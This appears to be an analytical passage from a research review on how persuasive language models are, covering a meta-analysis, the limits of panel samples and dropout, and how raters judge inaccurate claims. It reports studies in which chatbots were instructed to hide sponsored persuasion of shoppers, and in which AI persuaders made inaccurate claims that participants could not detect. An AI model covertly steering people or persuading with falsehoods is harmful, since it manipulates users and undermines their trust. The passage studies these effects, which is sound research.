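*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each estimate compared a language model with human persuaders. On average there was almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), though the 2026 experiments, with newer models and longer conversations, have since found a clear lead for AI. The 12 estimates varied a lot between studies (I² of 76 per cent), which can be mistaken for the missing evidence on how individuals differ.

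I² is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. It doesn't measure differences between people. If everyone in one study moved 2 points and everyone in another moved 8, I² could be close to 100 per cent even though people within each study didn't differ. And if every study contained the same 2 per cent of people who moved 40 points, I² would be zero. In this meta-analysis, I² also depends on the human persuaders, because each estimate is a gap between AI and humans. A study with weaker human writers would stand out even if the AI had moved readers by the usual amount.

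Hölbling and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from the model, the format and the subject. When they put all three into one analysis, it accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between studies, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages. They warn that the analysis may be overfitted, because it estimated six numbers from 12 data points.

Differences between chatbots need the same care. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often shoppers picked a sponsored product. When the chatbots had instructions to hide their persuasion, the rate ranged from 28.7 to 50.6 per cent depending on the model, against 20 per cent expected by chance. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even if they were real, they would show which chatbots persuade more shoppers, not whether some shoppers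 are easy for any chatbot to steer.

### Who is missing

These calculations all assume that the most movable people are in the sample. All seven studies in the meta-analysis recruited from online panels (Prolific, Lucid or Mechanical Turk), where people take surveys for money, and most participants were American. Both sets of British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used Prolific and admitted only fluent English speakers aged 18 or over. Before the conversation, the 2025 experiments turned away anyone who failed a writing test, and the 2026 experiments screened people by having GPT-4 judge whether they were engaging properly.

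These rules make sense for measuring an average, since careless answers add noise. But they also remove teenagers, people who struggle to write, and people too distracted or unwell to finish a task, and some of those people may be unusually easy to sway. Other people never join a panel. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations may respond differently. They might be easier to persuade, but they might also be harder, since people who sign up to chat with strangers for 14 minutes may be more open to persuasion than most.

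Under-representation makes a tail much harder to detect. If the most movable people are 2 per cent of the population but half as likely as others to join a panel, they are about 1 per cent of the sample. Even with a leftover standard deviation of 10, the variance check would need more than three times as many people as it would if they joined at the same rate as others.

Dropping out creates a similar gap. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after being assigned to a group but before giving a final answer. To check their results, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each missing answer with the person's first one, which treats everyone who left as unmoved. The averages hardly changed. But the share who left is about as large as the tail in these examples, so the check does little to show whether a tail exists.

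The people whose ratings train chatbots also differ from the participants in these studies. Panel members in the 2025 experiments received a fixed fee whatever they answered, and could leave after two exchanges. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues hired earned more for correct judgements. Annotators usually work from written guidelines on many items, so they have more practice at spotting a bad answer and more reason to look for one. Ordinary users who press thumbs up have no guidelines, fee or screening. Unusually persuadable people might therefore be rarer among annotators than on a panel, and more common among users. Both are guesses, because none of the persuasion experiments recruited annotators or sampled a chatbot's actual users.

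The 2026 experiments come closest to connecting the two roles, because participants also rated the persuader after each conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Errors in the automated fact-checking used to count inaccurate claims would weaken any correlation, but a figure so close to zero suggests that most participants could not spot the inaccuracies.

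That looks more like an error most raters share than a weakness of a few. An average correlation could still hide a minority who were especially impressed by false claims, and the public data might show one. Researchers would need to check whether the people who moved furthest also rated inaccurate persuaders highest, and whether they did so again in their next conversation.
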